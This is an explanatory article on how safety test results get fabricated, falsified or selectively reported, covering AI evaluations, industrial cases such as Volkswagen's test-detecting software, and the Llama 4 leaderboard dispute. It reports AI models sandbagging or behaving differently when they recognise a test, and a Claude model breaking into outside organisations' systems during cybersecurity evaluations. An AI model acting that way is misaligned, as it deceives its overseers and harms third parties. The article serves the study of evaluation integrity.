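# Fabricated and Falsified Safety Test Results in AI, and How Independent Checks Work

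## How a safety result is produced and where it can be made false

A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. AI developers use these evaluations to judge how risky a model is, and they publish many of the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), major decisions depend on the scores, including whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

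Outsiders rarely see those tests take place. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026). Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes similar in-house testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Readers of a published score rely on a long series of steps they did not see, and a mistake or deliberate change at any step can make the score wrong.

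### What counts as error and what counts as fraud

US rules on federally funded medical research provide usable definitions of fabrication and falsification. Fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). Falsification is manipulating "research materials, equipment, or processes", or "changing or omitting data or results", so that the research record misrepresents the research. The government revised the rules in 2024 but kept both definitions (Code of Federal Regulations, *Fabrication*, 2024; *Falsification*, 2024). The rules cover only biomedical and behavioural work supported by the US Public Health Service (eCFR, the online edition of the code). They would not normally apply to a developer's privately funded test of its own model, so for AI the definitions provide terminology rather than legal requirements.

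A developer fabricates a result if it reports a test it never ran, and falsifies one if it runs the test but deletes the bad answers. Rigging the test is also falsification, even if everyone then records the scores accurately.

Selective reporting means publishing only the favourable runs, model versions or tests without saying so. The federal definitions don't list it separately, but the worst cases count as falsification, which includes "omitting" data or results. In milder cases, a team picks one of several defensible test setups and doesn't mention the others, and reasonable people will disagree about whether the record still accurately represents the work.

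A wrong result is not in itself misconduct. A federal finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, a guilty state of mind, and proof that the allegation is more likely true than not. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees these rules, defines three such states of mind in its *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026). People act intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of it, and recklessly if they are indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Showing that researchers should have taken more care is not enough unless they knew of the risk in the case at hand.

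A wrong number looks the same whether somebody mistyped it or made it up, but intent matters because a mistake calls for a correction, while deliberate falsification casts doubt on all of the person's other work. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) therefore recommends that investigators also look through a suspect's other papers and grant applications. It suggests asking whether the error is scientifically plausible, whether the person took reasonable steps to correct it, and, where there are many errors, whether most of them pushed the data towards the hypothesis. Emails, file metadata and successive drafts help to establish intent. Destroying records after learning of an allegation is also evidence of misconduct, as is claiming to have them and refusing to hand them over.

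### The steps of an evaluation

The table gives invented examples of each kind of failure at each step. The paragraphs below explain several of its terms.

| Step | Honest error | Selective reporting | Falsification | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Loading an old version by mistake | Testing five versions, reporting the safest | Testing a specially tamed version and labelling it as the release | Reporting scores for a version nobody tested |
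| Safeguards | Leaving a filter on by accident | Reporting only the run with filters on | Turning filters on and writing that they were off | Inventing the run with filters off |
| Elicitation | Cutting answers short through a bug | Reporting the weaker of two prompting methods | Crippling the prompts and describing them as full effort | Describing expert prompting that never happened |
| Task set | Including duplicate questions | Reporting three question sets out of eight | Deleting failed questions after seeing the scores | Citing a question set that does not exist |
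| Harness | Logging a crashed tool as a failed task | Reporting the more flattering of two setups | Programming the software to block bad answers during tests only | Writing log entries by hand |
| Transcripts | Losing files in a disk fault | Showing reviewers only the clean ones | Editing what the model wrote | Composing conversations that never took place |
| Grading | Mistaking a warning for a refusal | Running two graders, reporting the kinder | Overwriting grades | Entering grades for answers nobody graded |
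| Averaging | Using the wrong formula | Giving the overall mean, hiding the worst category | Dropping bad runs and misstating how many there were | Inventing repeat runs and an error margin |
| System card | Pasting in an old figure | Leaving out a failed test | Changing a figure on its way to print | Printing a result with no test behind it |
| Release decision | Misreading a threshold | Briefing managers on good results only | Moving the pass mark afterwards and backdating it | Recording a review that nobody held |

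A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Training produces many, and Anthropic tests the final one unless it notes otherwise. An outside evaluator may get a different one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model. Testing a stronger version would, if anything, overstate the danger. The best-known dispute about versions concerns Meta's Llama 4, whose 2025 leaderboard entry was a different version from the one released to the public.

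Next, someone decides which safeguards to leave on during the test. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version with none. Testing the version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who gets past them, while testing a version with safeguards shows what an ordinary user would encounter. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. In it, they warn that developers who report only results with safeguards on make a model seem less dangerous than it would be once people find a way around them.

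Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. In a test of dangerous skills, weak elicitation lowers the score and makes the model look safer. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses the large developers of doing too little elicitation and of sharing too little for outsiders to tell how much that matters. Anthropic admitted that it had "under-elicited" Claude Opus 4.6 on one test of sabotage strategy, badly enough to undermine its confidence in the result, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

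The choice of tasks can change a score substantially even when nobody cheats. Results shift when testers replace multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones or just reorder the answer options, according to Anthropic's recommendations, which Ryan cites in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Conversation length matters far more in some areas. In tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1, with no added instructions, answered 99.3% of single risky messages harmlessly but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (±14 points) of longer simulated conversations. A report that gave only the 99.3% figure could mislead readers without containing a false number.

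The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does. Claude Fable 5 caused trouble for outside testers at this step because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place when its safeguards blocked a question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted the substitute's answers and published a blended score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. In a third test, the software recorded the switch in a separate log entry but not in the response, so a harness that read only responses would have recorded one model's answers as another's.

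A transcript records everything the model wrote and did, including details that a score leaves out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in July 2026 the company reviewed stored transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations.

A person, or more often another AI model, then grades the answers. Kumari reports Anthropic's caution that an AI grader may pass a harmful answer because it comes with a warning. Strict grading errs the other way, by flagging acceptable answers. In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's grading, which it describes as deliberately conservative, flagged many such answers even when they discouraged drug use.

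The rule for combining repeated tries affects the result. Anthropic once planned to count a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved a good deal. Such a model averages 10%, but its chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *New website analyzing AI companies’ model evals* criticises Anthropic for abandoning the stricter rule, but acknowledges that a reasonable person at the company disagrees.

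The results that remain go into the system card and to the people who decide on release. Haste is a risk at this stage. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, resigned in the autumn of 2026, complaining that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. His complaint was about pace and culture, not false results. OpenAI replied, in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It had just cancelled a model because of problems found in testing. Bad results can therefore stop a launch, which gives developers an obvious motive to make them look better.

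### Who can make a result false, and in which direction

The developer controls most of the steps above and has the most obvious reason to understate danger. It can also gain from overstating danger, because a model that seems dangerous also seems capable. An outside evaluator might soften a result to keep a client, or exaggerate a threat to win attention and funding.

The model itself can also make a result false. It may recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that a model could do this on human instruction or of its own accord, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment. The federal definitions fit this case poorly because they depend on the state of mind of a human respondent. They still apply sensibly to the staff, who have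 made an honest error in publishing a sandbagged score only if they did not know about the sandbagging.

### 940 refusals out of 1,000

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 940. An honest report would give a refusal rate of 94%. Repeating the test would almost certainly not produce 99% by luck, because with 1,000 independent requests the standard error is about 0.75 percentage points, which puts 99% more than six standard errors away. A developer who wanted to report 99% could do so in at least four other ways.

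**A faulty grader.** The automatic grader counts any answer containing a warning as a refusal. Because 50 of the 60 harmful answers contain one, the refusal count rises by 50 to 990, and nobody notices. This is an honest error, and a person can find it by reading the transcripts. About one in twenty of the 990 supposed refusals is wrong, so someone who reads 100 of them at random should find around five and has less than a 1% chance of finding none. If an engineer had emailed a manager about the fault before publication and the manager had ignored it, this would instead be recklessness, which the federal definition describes as indifference to a known risk.

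**A second run with protections on.** The developer repeats the test with safety instructions in place, gets 990 refusals, and publishes only that run without mentioning the instructions. Both runs are real, so this is selective reporting. A complete log of runs, with the settings for each, would reveal it. Anthropic found a similar difference when it tested Fable 5.1, which responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests through its programming interface with no added instructions, and to 99.53% on its consumer site, where instructions apply. Anthropic published both figures side by side under clear headings. Publishing only the second would have been just as accurate but much more misleading.

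**Deleted questions.** After seeing the scores, someone deletes 50 of the 60 requests that the model answered, on the pretext that they were ambiguous. This raises the refusal rate to 940 of 950, or 98.9%, which rounds to 99%. Omitting results to misrepresent the research is falsification. A dated copy of the original question list would reveal the deletion, ideally one that an outsider has held since before the test began.

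Someone can invent a result by typing "990" or by reporting a new test that never happened. A real run leaves 1,000 transcripts and matching records of computer use, which an invented result lacks. The culprit could forge the transcripts, but they would not match the server logs.

All four developers print "99% refused", and so does a fifth, whose model really did refuse 990. Readers can't tell from the figure how it was produced, and McCaslin and colleagues observe that reports such as system cards often omit basic details of method. Their standard has 28 criteria, some of which would catch parts of the falsification in the example. These include reporting the number of questions in the original test and in the version used, the safeguards active during testing, and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human ones.

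Readers also can't usually count on someone else having checked a result. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers for any independent replication, third-party audit or outside adversarial test of the central claim, and found none. The sample is tiny, was coded by one person, and consists of research papers rather than system cards. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such a check runs up to 27.8%, so these checks could be uncommon rather than absent.

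Fuller reporting helps most against error and omission. It helps much less against fabrication, since a person who invents a test run can also invent the number of questions. McCaslin and colleagues say their standard rates the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Some details have to stay private because they would help someone build a weapon. For those details, they propose that the developer show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

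## Case records from other industries: falsified toxicology, emissions and parts tests

Long before AI developers did, makers of chemicals, cars, reactor parts and security equipment tested their own products, or paid laboratories to test them, and asked regulators and customers to trust the results without seeing the tests. Some of those results were false. Investigators could inspect notebooks and question staff under oath, so the records often describe the falsification in detail.

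### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Northbrook, Illinois, tested chemicals on animals for manufacturers, which used its reports as evidence that their products were safe. In the early 1970s it was the largest private laboratory in the United States. It conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of all the tests done in the country's private laboratories.

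In many important studies, technicians fed a chemical to rats for two years and recorded their weights, tumours and deaths. In 1981 a federal grand jury charged that IBT's report on one such study, of the antibacterial soap ingredient trichlorocarbanilide, was false. The report described a 24-month study, although many of the animals had spent much less time in it, and its mortality tables under-counted the deaths. Animal caretakers said that live animals had replaced dead ones without disclosure. A replacement rat gets less of the chemical and has less time to fall ill, so the swap makes the substance look safer even if every later measurement is accurate.

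In a later lawsuit, Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, testified about IBT's studies of PCBs, a family of insulating chemicals made by Monsanto. He said that nobody had collected the rats' weights for some intervals, and that he watched his superior, Paul Wright, make up the missing numbers "out of his head".

Clients paid IBT for studies they could use as evidence to get their products approved. It is less clear how much the clients knew. Wright worked for Monsanto before and after his time at IBT. In 1975 a Monsanto manager objected to a draft that called one PCB product "slightly tumorigenic", and IBT's president changed it to say that the product did not appear to cause cancer. In 1978 government inspectors found evidence that Monsanto had known of significant problems at IBT before submitting two other IBT reports. Monsanto denied wrongdoing.

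Adrian Gross, an investigator at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uncovered the fraud by checking IBT's raw data. In April 1976 he read an IBT study of the drug naproxen and thought it unrealistic. He went to the laboratory and found the abbreviation "TBD/TDA" throughout the underlying records, meaning that an animal's body was too badly decomposed to examine. FDA auditors eventually rejected 618 of the 867 IBT studies they checked, or 71%. In October 1983 a federal court convicted Wright and two other former IBT officials of mail fraud and making false statements. IBT's founder, Joseph Calandra, had left the trial for heart surgery.

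In April 1982, after IBT had been discredited for false test results, a union federation and an environmental group complained that some 200 pesticides registered on the basis of the laboratory's studies were still in use, while the public could not see the studies.

### Good Laboratory Practice

Regulators wrote new rules well before the verdict. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a short history from a professional body for research quality, says a wider FDA survey found similar problems at other companies. The FDA traces its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules to those inspections. It issued the rules in December 1978, and they took effect the following June. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which registers pesticides, set similar standards in 1983. The EPA (1983) said it had proposed them after learning of the allegations against IBT.

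Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is mainly meant to let someone else reconstruct a study afterwards. It does not ensure that the experiment was a good one. Before work starts, the laboratory must approve a written study plan that sets out the purpose and methods, and it must record and justify any later change, such as dosing for less than the planned 24 months.

Staff must record data promptly, sign and date each entry, and correct errors without hiding the original. The laboratory must keep the raw data for years after the study ends. It must have a quality assurance unit, separate from the people who run the study, to inspect the work in progress and compare the final report with the raw data. Government inspectors can visit and examine the records, and the FDA will not consider a study from a laboratory that refuses to let them in.

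Rules like these would have preserved the question list and the log of runs needed to check the developer with 940 refusals.

### Craven Laboratories

Craven Laboratories, of Austin, Texas, was the first chemical testing laboratory to face criminal charges in the United States after Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules took effect. It measured pesticide residues on food, and the EPA used the results to set safe levels. According to the Department of Justice's *Laboratories' Owner Sentenced to Prison for Falsifying Pesticide Tests* (1994), a whistleblower reported in the summer of 1990 that the laboratory was using "tricks" to falsify tests for as many as 20 pesticides in more than 50 common foods.

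Pesticide manufacturers helped raise the alarm in this case by telling the EPA that same summer that they suspected Craven of manipulating data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probes Claim That Lab Falsified Data on Pesticides*. A scheduled EPA inspection in September added to the evidence, and a criminal investigation followed. Monsanto was a victim this time, one of the agrochemical companies that had paid the laboratory for worthless work. The Department of Justice put the cost to the companies at about $15 million.

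Prosecutors charged the owner, Don Craven, along with several technicians and the head of the quality assurance unit, whose job under GLP was to catch such fraud. Craven pleaded guilty four days into his trial. In February 1994 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, and fourteen other employees received sentences. The EPA began replacing the studies and said the fraud had not compromised the food supply. The main response was prosecution and repeat testing under existing rules.

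ENSSER, a European network of scientists critical of industry testing, argues that governments should have responded to IBT and Craven by setting up an independent testing system, instead of promoting GLP, a quality management scheme that left the tests with industry and its contractors. The charge against Craven's head of quality assurance supports this objection, since an internal checker depends on the laboratory for a job. But the records GLP requires still make fraud harder, because forging a complete set takes more work than typing in a false number, and probably more accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

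Outside inspectors can miss fraud too. The drug company Able Laboratories passed several FDA inspections before the agency uncovered large-scale falsification there in 2005, according to Chromatography Online (2025). Falsification has continued since then. The Department of Justice's *CEO among those guilty of falsifying wastewater test results* (2026) reports that the former head of a Texas laboratory and two other people admitted falsifying wastewater data or helping to do so.

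### Volkswagen

Volkswagen falsified emissions tests by using software that detected when a test was under way and changed how the car ran. The reported figures were accurate readings of the exhaust emissions during the test.

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must apply to the EPA for a certificate and submit emissions test results. It must also describe any device that alters the emission controls, as the Department of Justice set out in its plea agreement with Volkswagen. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that turned the controls fully on only during tests, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

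The official emissions test takes place on rollers, with the car held still while its wheels turn. A driver follows a fixed, published speed pattern. The main US city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues) reconstructed how cars detected the test from the engine computer's software and leaked technical documents.

The software initially treated each drive as a test. At start-up it checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, but the limits were so broad that ordinary journeys usually met them too. It then compared the distance travelled over time with pairs of upper and lower curves drawn around the known test patterns. Once the distance fell outside every pair, the software stopped treating the drive as a test and switched to engine settings that polluted more. For example, a car travelling at 120 km/h covers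 20 km in ten minutes, which is farther than the city test goes in thirty-one.

Later versions also used the steering wheel's angle to detect tests. For three of the ten pairs of curves, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees from centre for about a second was enough to rule out a test, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't turn corners.

The software did not have to detect tests perfectly, as long as it erred toward assuming a test. Mistaking an ordinary drive for a test only made the car run clean for longer than necessary, whereas missing a test could have exposed the company. The equivalent in AI is evaluation awareness, which a model can show even if nobody programmed it to.

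Contag and colleagues found a potential defeat device, the legal term for such software, in 406 of the 926 software images they examined. They also found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had created it and Volkswagen had enabled it. This is their inference from technical documents, not a court finding.

The software let Volkswagen avoid an engineering trade-off. James Liang, one of its engineers, admitted that he and his colleagues had realised the planned engine could not both satisfy customers and meet the new US emissions limits. New York's attorney general alleged that in normal use the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles, when the rules required 120,000. German prosecutors also accuse staff of seeking high company profits to benefit through their own salaries and bonuses, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*.

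Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment. The engineers drove the cars over five routes in California and sent two of them to a state laboratory for the official test (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). The table shows the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, for which the legal limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

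| Car | On the road | Official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads | Not tested |

On the road, car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre as it did in the laboratory. The team looked for ordinary explanations, but none of the cars showed a fault code and all had fairly low mileage. Cold starts normally increase these emissions, but the engines were already warm on the road. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, car B averaged six times the limit, although it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

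Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating or name the makes of car, and they warned against generalising from three vehicles. The following year, the university's news service linked the two worst results to Volkswagen in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015). Thiruvengadam (2019), who carried out the road tests, said the project award was about $69,387 and that serendipity played a major role. He said the university investigated and California's air regulator then "carried the torch".

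Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, shortly before the EPA publicly accused it of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The plea agreement also required an independent monitor for three years. Volkswagen would propose candidates and the Department of Justice would choose one, whom the company could not employ for at least two years after the monitorship ended.

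The guilt of many individuals remains undecided. A German court convicted four former managers in 2025, but the verdict is under appeal. cash.ch's *VW-Dieselaffäre* reports that a fifth fraud trial has opened against seven more people, with hearings scheduled until December 2028.

A week after its accusation, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. European officials were already working on a road test before the scandal broke (ICCT 2014). The United States still had no on-road standard for ordinary cars when West Virginia University (2017) reported further tests, in which vehicles exceeded the laboratory limits by 3 to 20 times on the road. Daniel Carder, who worked on both studies, cautioned that an absolute comparison was impossible without such a standard. A large gap between road and laboratory results is a reason to investigate a manufacturer, but it does not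 prove cheating.

### South Korea's forged nuclear certificates

Power stations rely on certificates to show that parts have passed their tests, so a supplier who forges one can sell a part that nobody has properly tested. In November 2012, South Korea shut down two nuclear reactors after discovering parts with fake certificates. Prosecutors had charged about 100 people by October 2013, including a former top official of the state utility.

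The response included replacing parts and searching for more forgeries. In February 2014 the country's nuclear regulator reported that 8 of 2,075 samples of foreign-made components had come with fake documents. A part with a forged certificate may still be sound, but the operator has no basis for knowing that. A safer check is to ask the laboratory named on the certificate whether it ever tested the part, because a good forgery has all the right details and reading it more carefully may not expose it.

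### Sniffex

The makers of Sniffex, a handheld device that Homeland Safety International sold as an explosives detector, exaggerated what it could do. Journalists compared it to a divining rod. At a public demonstration by the company's president, it failed when the user did not know where the explosives were. In a US Navy test, it did not react when two trucks carrying half a ton of explosives passed within 20 feet. The Navy's testers concluded that it did not work, but the US military still bought eight of the devices for $50,000.

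Hiding the location matters because a person who knows it can tilt the device towards the right spot, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose testers put explosives in one of ten boxes and tell nobody in the room which one. A useless detector will find the right box one time in ten, but its chance of doing so five times in a row is one in 100,000.

Most of the money came from selling shares. In 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that insiders had made $32 million by issuing false press releases and selling stock as the price rose. One release announced "impressive" results from tests by a New Mexico research institute. According to the commission, the company's chief executive had run those tests, and the results were inconclusive. One defendant settled with the commission and later pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The authorities used existing fraud law, and no testing rule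 for detectors seems to have followed.

### How the cases came to light

No single kind of check would have caught all of these frauds. Gross found the fraud at IBT by reading raw data, but an inspector who read Volkswagen's emissions records would have found genuine measurements. California's laboratory repeated the official test on the two suspect cars, and both passed. An independent re-test is weak evidence if the product can detect that it is being tested.

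The road tests worked because the software could not detect that the cars were being tested. Blind tests of Sniffex worked in a similar way, because its operator did not know the answer. Both methods cost far less than the frauds they exposed, and neither required internal company files. Thompson and colleagues could use cars of the kind that anyone could buy, but an outsider who wants to check an AI developer's result for a model without safeguards usually can't get that version unless the developer provides it.

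Outside measurements are less useful for showing who was responsible and whether they meant to deceive. Investigators needed people such as Smith, Liang and the Craven whistleblower for that. However, a worried insider doesn't always expose a fraud. Otis Fancher, a toxicologist at IBT, wrote to colleagues as early as 1972 that much of the data was "fudged" or carelessly collected, but the FDA did not begin its investigation until 1976.

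Luck also helped expose the fraud. Gross noticed an IBT study for the drug company Syntex after a whistleblower had raised concerns about Syntex itself. The researchers who exposed Volkswagen had set out to study how diesel cars performed on American roads.

### How common such fraud is

These records prove that companies and laboratories sometimes falsify safety tests, even when prison is a possible penalty, but they don't show how often it happens. Five known frauds could be the only five, or they could be five of fifty if investigators catch one in ten. Nobody knows the detection rate, because calculating it would require counting the frauds that went undetected.

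The percentages in these cases do not show how common falsification is. The FDA's 71% comes from audited studies at a laboratory already under suspicion, and some of the rejected studies may have been careless rather than fraudulent. Contag and colleagues searched for a known device in software that came largely from the company that had admitted using it, so their 406 out of 926 is weak evidence about other carmakers. The Korean figure, about 0.4%, is the closest to a routine count, but it covers only foreign-made components and forgeries that the regulator recognised.

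The known cases may also be unusually easy to detect. IBT's staff left notes about rotting animals in their own files, and Volkswagen's cars released measurable pollution on public roads. A more careful fraud might leave no such evidence, or might stay hidden for decades. Mitsubishi Motors admitted in 2016 that it had cheated on mileage tests for 25 years, so a list of known cases from 2015 would have omitted it.

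## Case records from AI: inflated scores and false test claims

AI companies have published misleading results too. The known cases mostly concern how capable or accurate a product is, not how dangerous it is. The evidence ranges from an admission made to federal prosecutors to an anonymous web forum post.

### Llama 4

Meta released the language models Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. In its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by ratings calculated from these votes, and Maverick came second.

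The rating was for what Meta called an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. People could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the matches, in which the experimental version tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When the site adjusted its ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, so presentation probably explains only part of its appeal. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. The site promised to change its policies.

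VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reports that Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, called the results "fake". That goes too far, because real people voted for a real model, and Meta labelled it experimental in the same sentence as the score. But the sentence was about Maverick's value for money, and a reader could easily have taken 1417 as the rating of the product on offer. Whether this was falsification or just poor disclosure depends on how clearly the words "experimental chat version" distinguished the tested model from that product.

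Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in an interview published in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved.

LeCun was senior enough to know how the company reacted, but he may not have seen the testing himself. He has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was also leaving to start his own company after falling out with Meta over its direction. His statement fits what outsiders had already found on LMArena, but it refers to several benchmarks, and he did not name the others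 in the quoted remarks.

A more serious allegation remains unproven. Soon after the launch, someone claiming to be a Meta researcher wrote on a Chinese-language forum that the company's leaders had suggested mixing questions from various benchmarks into Llama 4's training. A model trained on test questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers. VentureBeat described the post as unverified, and forum users doubted that it was authentic.

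Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied the allegation, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He attributed the models' uneven performance to services that had not finished setting them up. Some score differences had innocent causes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score on its index from 36 to 43, mostly by accepting answers in a different format. LeCun's statement does not confirm the forum post, because a team can pick different models for different tests without training any of them on the test questions.

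### Private testing on LMArena

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem on LMArena extended far beyond one model. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest.

The researchers collected records of about two million matches involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find unannounced models, they also collected about 5,800 matches from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, bringing its total to 43. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it.

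Developers did not have to publish the scores of their private variants, so they could test many and release only the one that scored best. Singh and colleagues did not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta or any other developer had gained this way.

They tested the effect by submitting the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

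LMArena correctly objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. Each margin was about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from this chance variation.

### The best of 27

Suppose a developer submits 27 variants that are all equally good. Chance variation in the votes moves each rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, about what the margins for Aya-Vision-8B imply. Each variant then has an 84% chance of scoring less than 10 points above its true rating. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.84²⁷, or about 1%, so at least one will almost certainly score 10 or more points too high.

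The best of the 27 scores will typically be about 20 points too high. Each variant has a 97.5% chance of scoring less than 19.6 points above its true rating. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.975²⁷, or about one half, so the median error of the best score is about 19.6 points. The average error is slightly higher, at 20.0 points, because the best score is occasionally far higher.

| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the best score |
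|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten variants, so a limit of 20 or 30 would achieve little. Singh and colleagues suggested allowing at most three variants at a time and permanently publishing every score.

On the usual rating scale, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of matches, excluding ties. Ratings are so close together that this small difference in quality can move a model several places, but it would not normally move one thirty. Luck among equal variants is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between the two Mavericks. Meta had tuned the higher-ranked one for conversation.

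The same calculation applies to safety tests. The developer whose model refuses 94% of harmful requests, with a standard error of 0.75 percentage points, could test 27 equally safe checkpoints, each on a fresh set of 1,000 requests. If it reported only the best score, it could expect to publish about 95.5%. Reaching 99% would require worse misconduct than selective reporting.

### LMArena's reply

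In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of the criticism. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also said that larger companies submitted more models because they built more. According to LMArena, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, including those that handle images, more than OpenAI or xAI had.

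The two sides also gave very different figures for the benefit of private testing. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures must be from different simulations, because the gain rises with the number of variants. LMArena pointed out that the size of the effect depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

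The disagreement is partly about what to count. The simulated variants differed in true quality, so the best score reflected both quality and luck, whereas LMArena counted only luck. In the arithmetic above, LMArena's 11 points correspond to noise of about 5 points instead of 10, which is plausible because more votes make a rating more precise. If the developer releases the winning variant, the improvement in quality is real, and LMArena reasonably says that helping developers find their best model is good. If the developer releases a different variant, the whole gain is misleading.

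LMArena also said that luck affects a rating less as new people vote. It had been announcing ratings once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena now promised to mark the released model's rating as provisional until it had collected another 2,000 votes after release. For a model with 2,000 votes at release, the new votes would reduce a 20-point error to 10 points, assuming the site counts old and new votes equally. Further votes would eventually remove the error, but models get most of their publicity at launch.

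In an earlier reply, LMArena had said that it published scores only for models that developers released publicly, to stop them from just reporting their highest score. Willison objected that the site still rewarded developers for submitting dozens of models and releasing whichever scored best, while the public lost useful information about the others. The policy had also failed to keep the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard.

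Singh and colleagues were also concerned that large developers could collect the questions visitors asked and train on them. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In one month's sample, 7.3% of questions reappeared word for word the next month, so developers can use one month's questions to prepare a model for the next month's.

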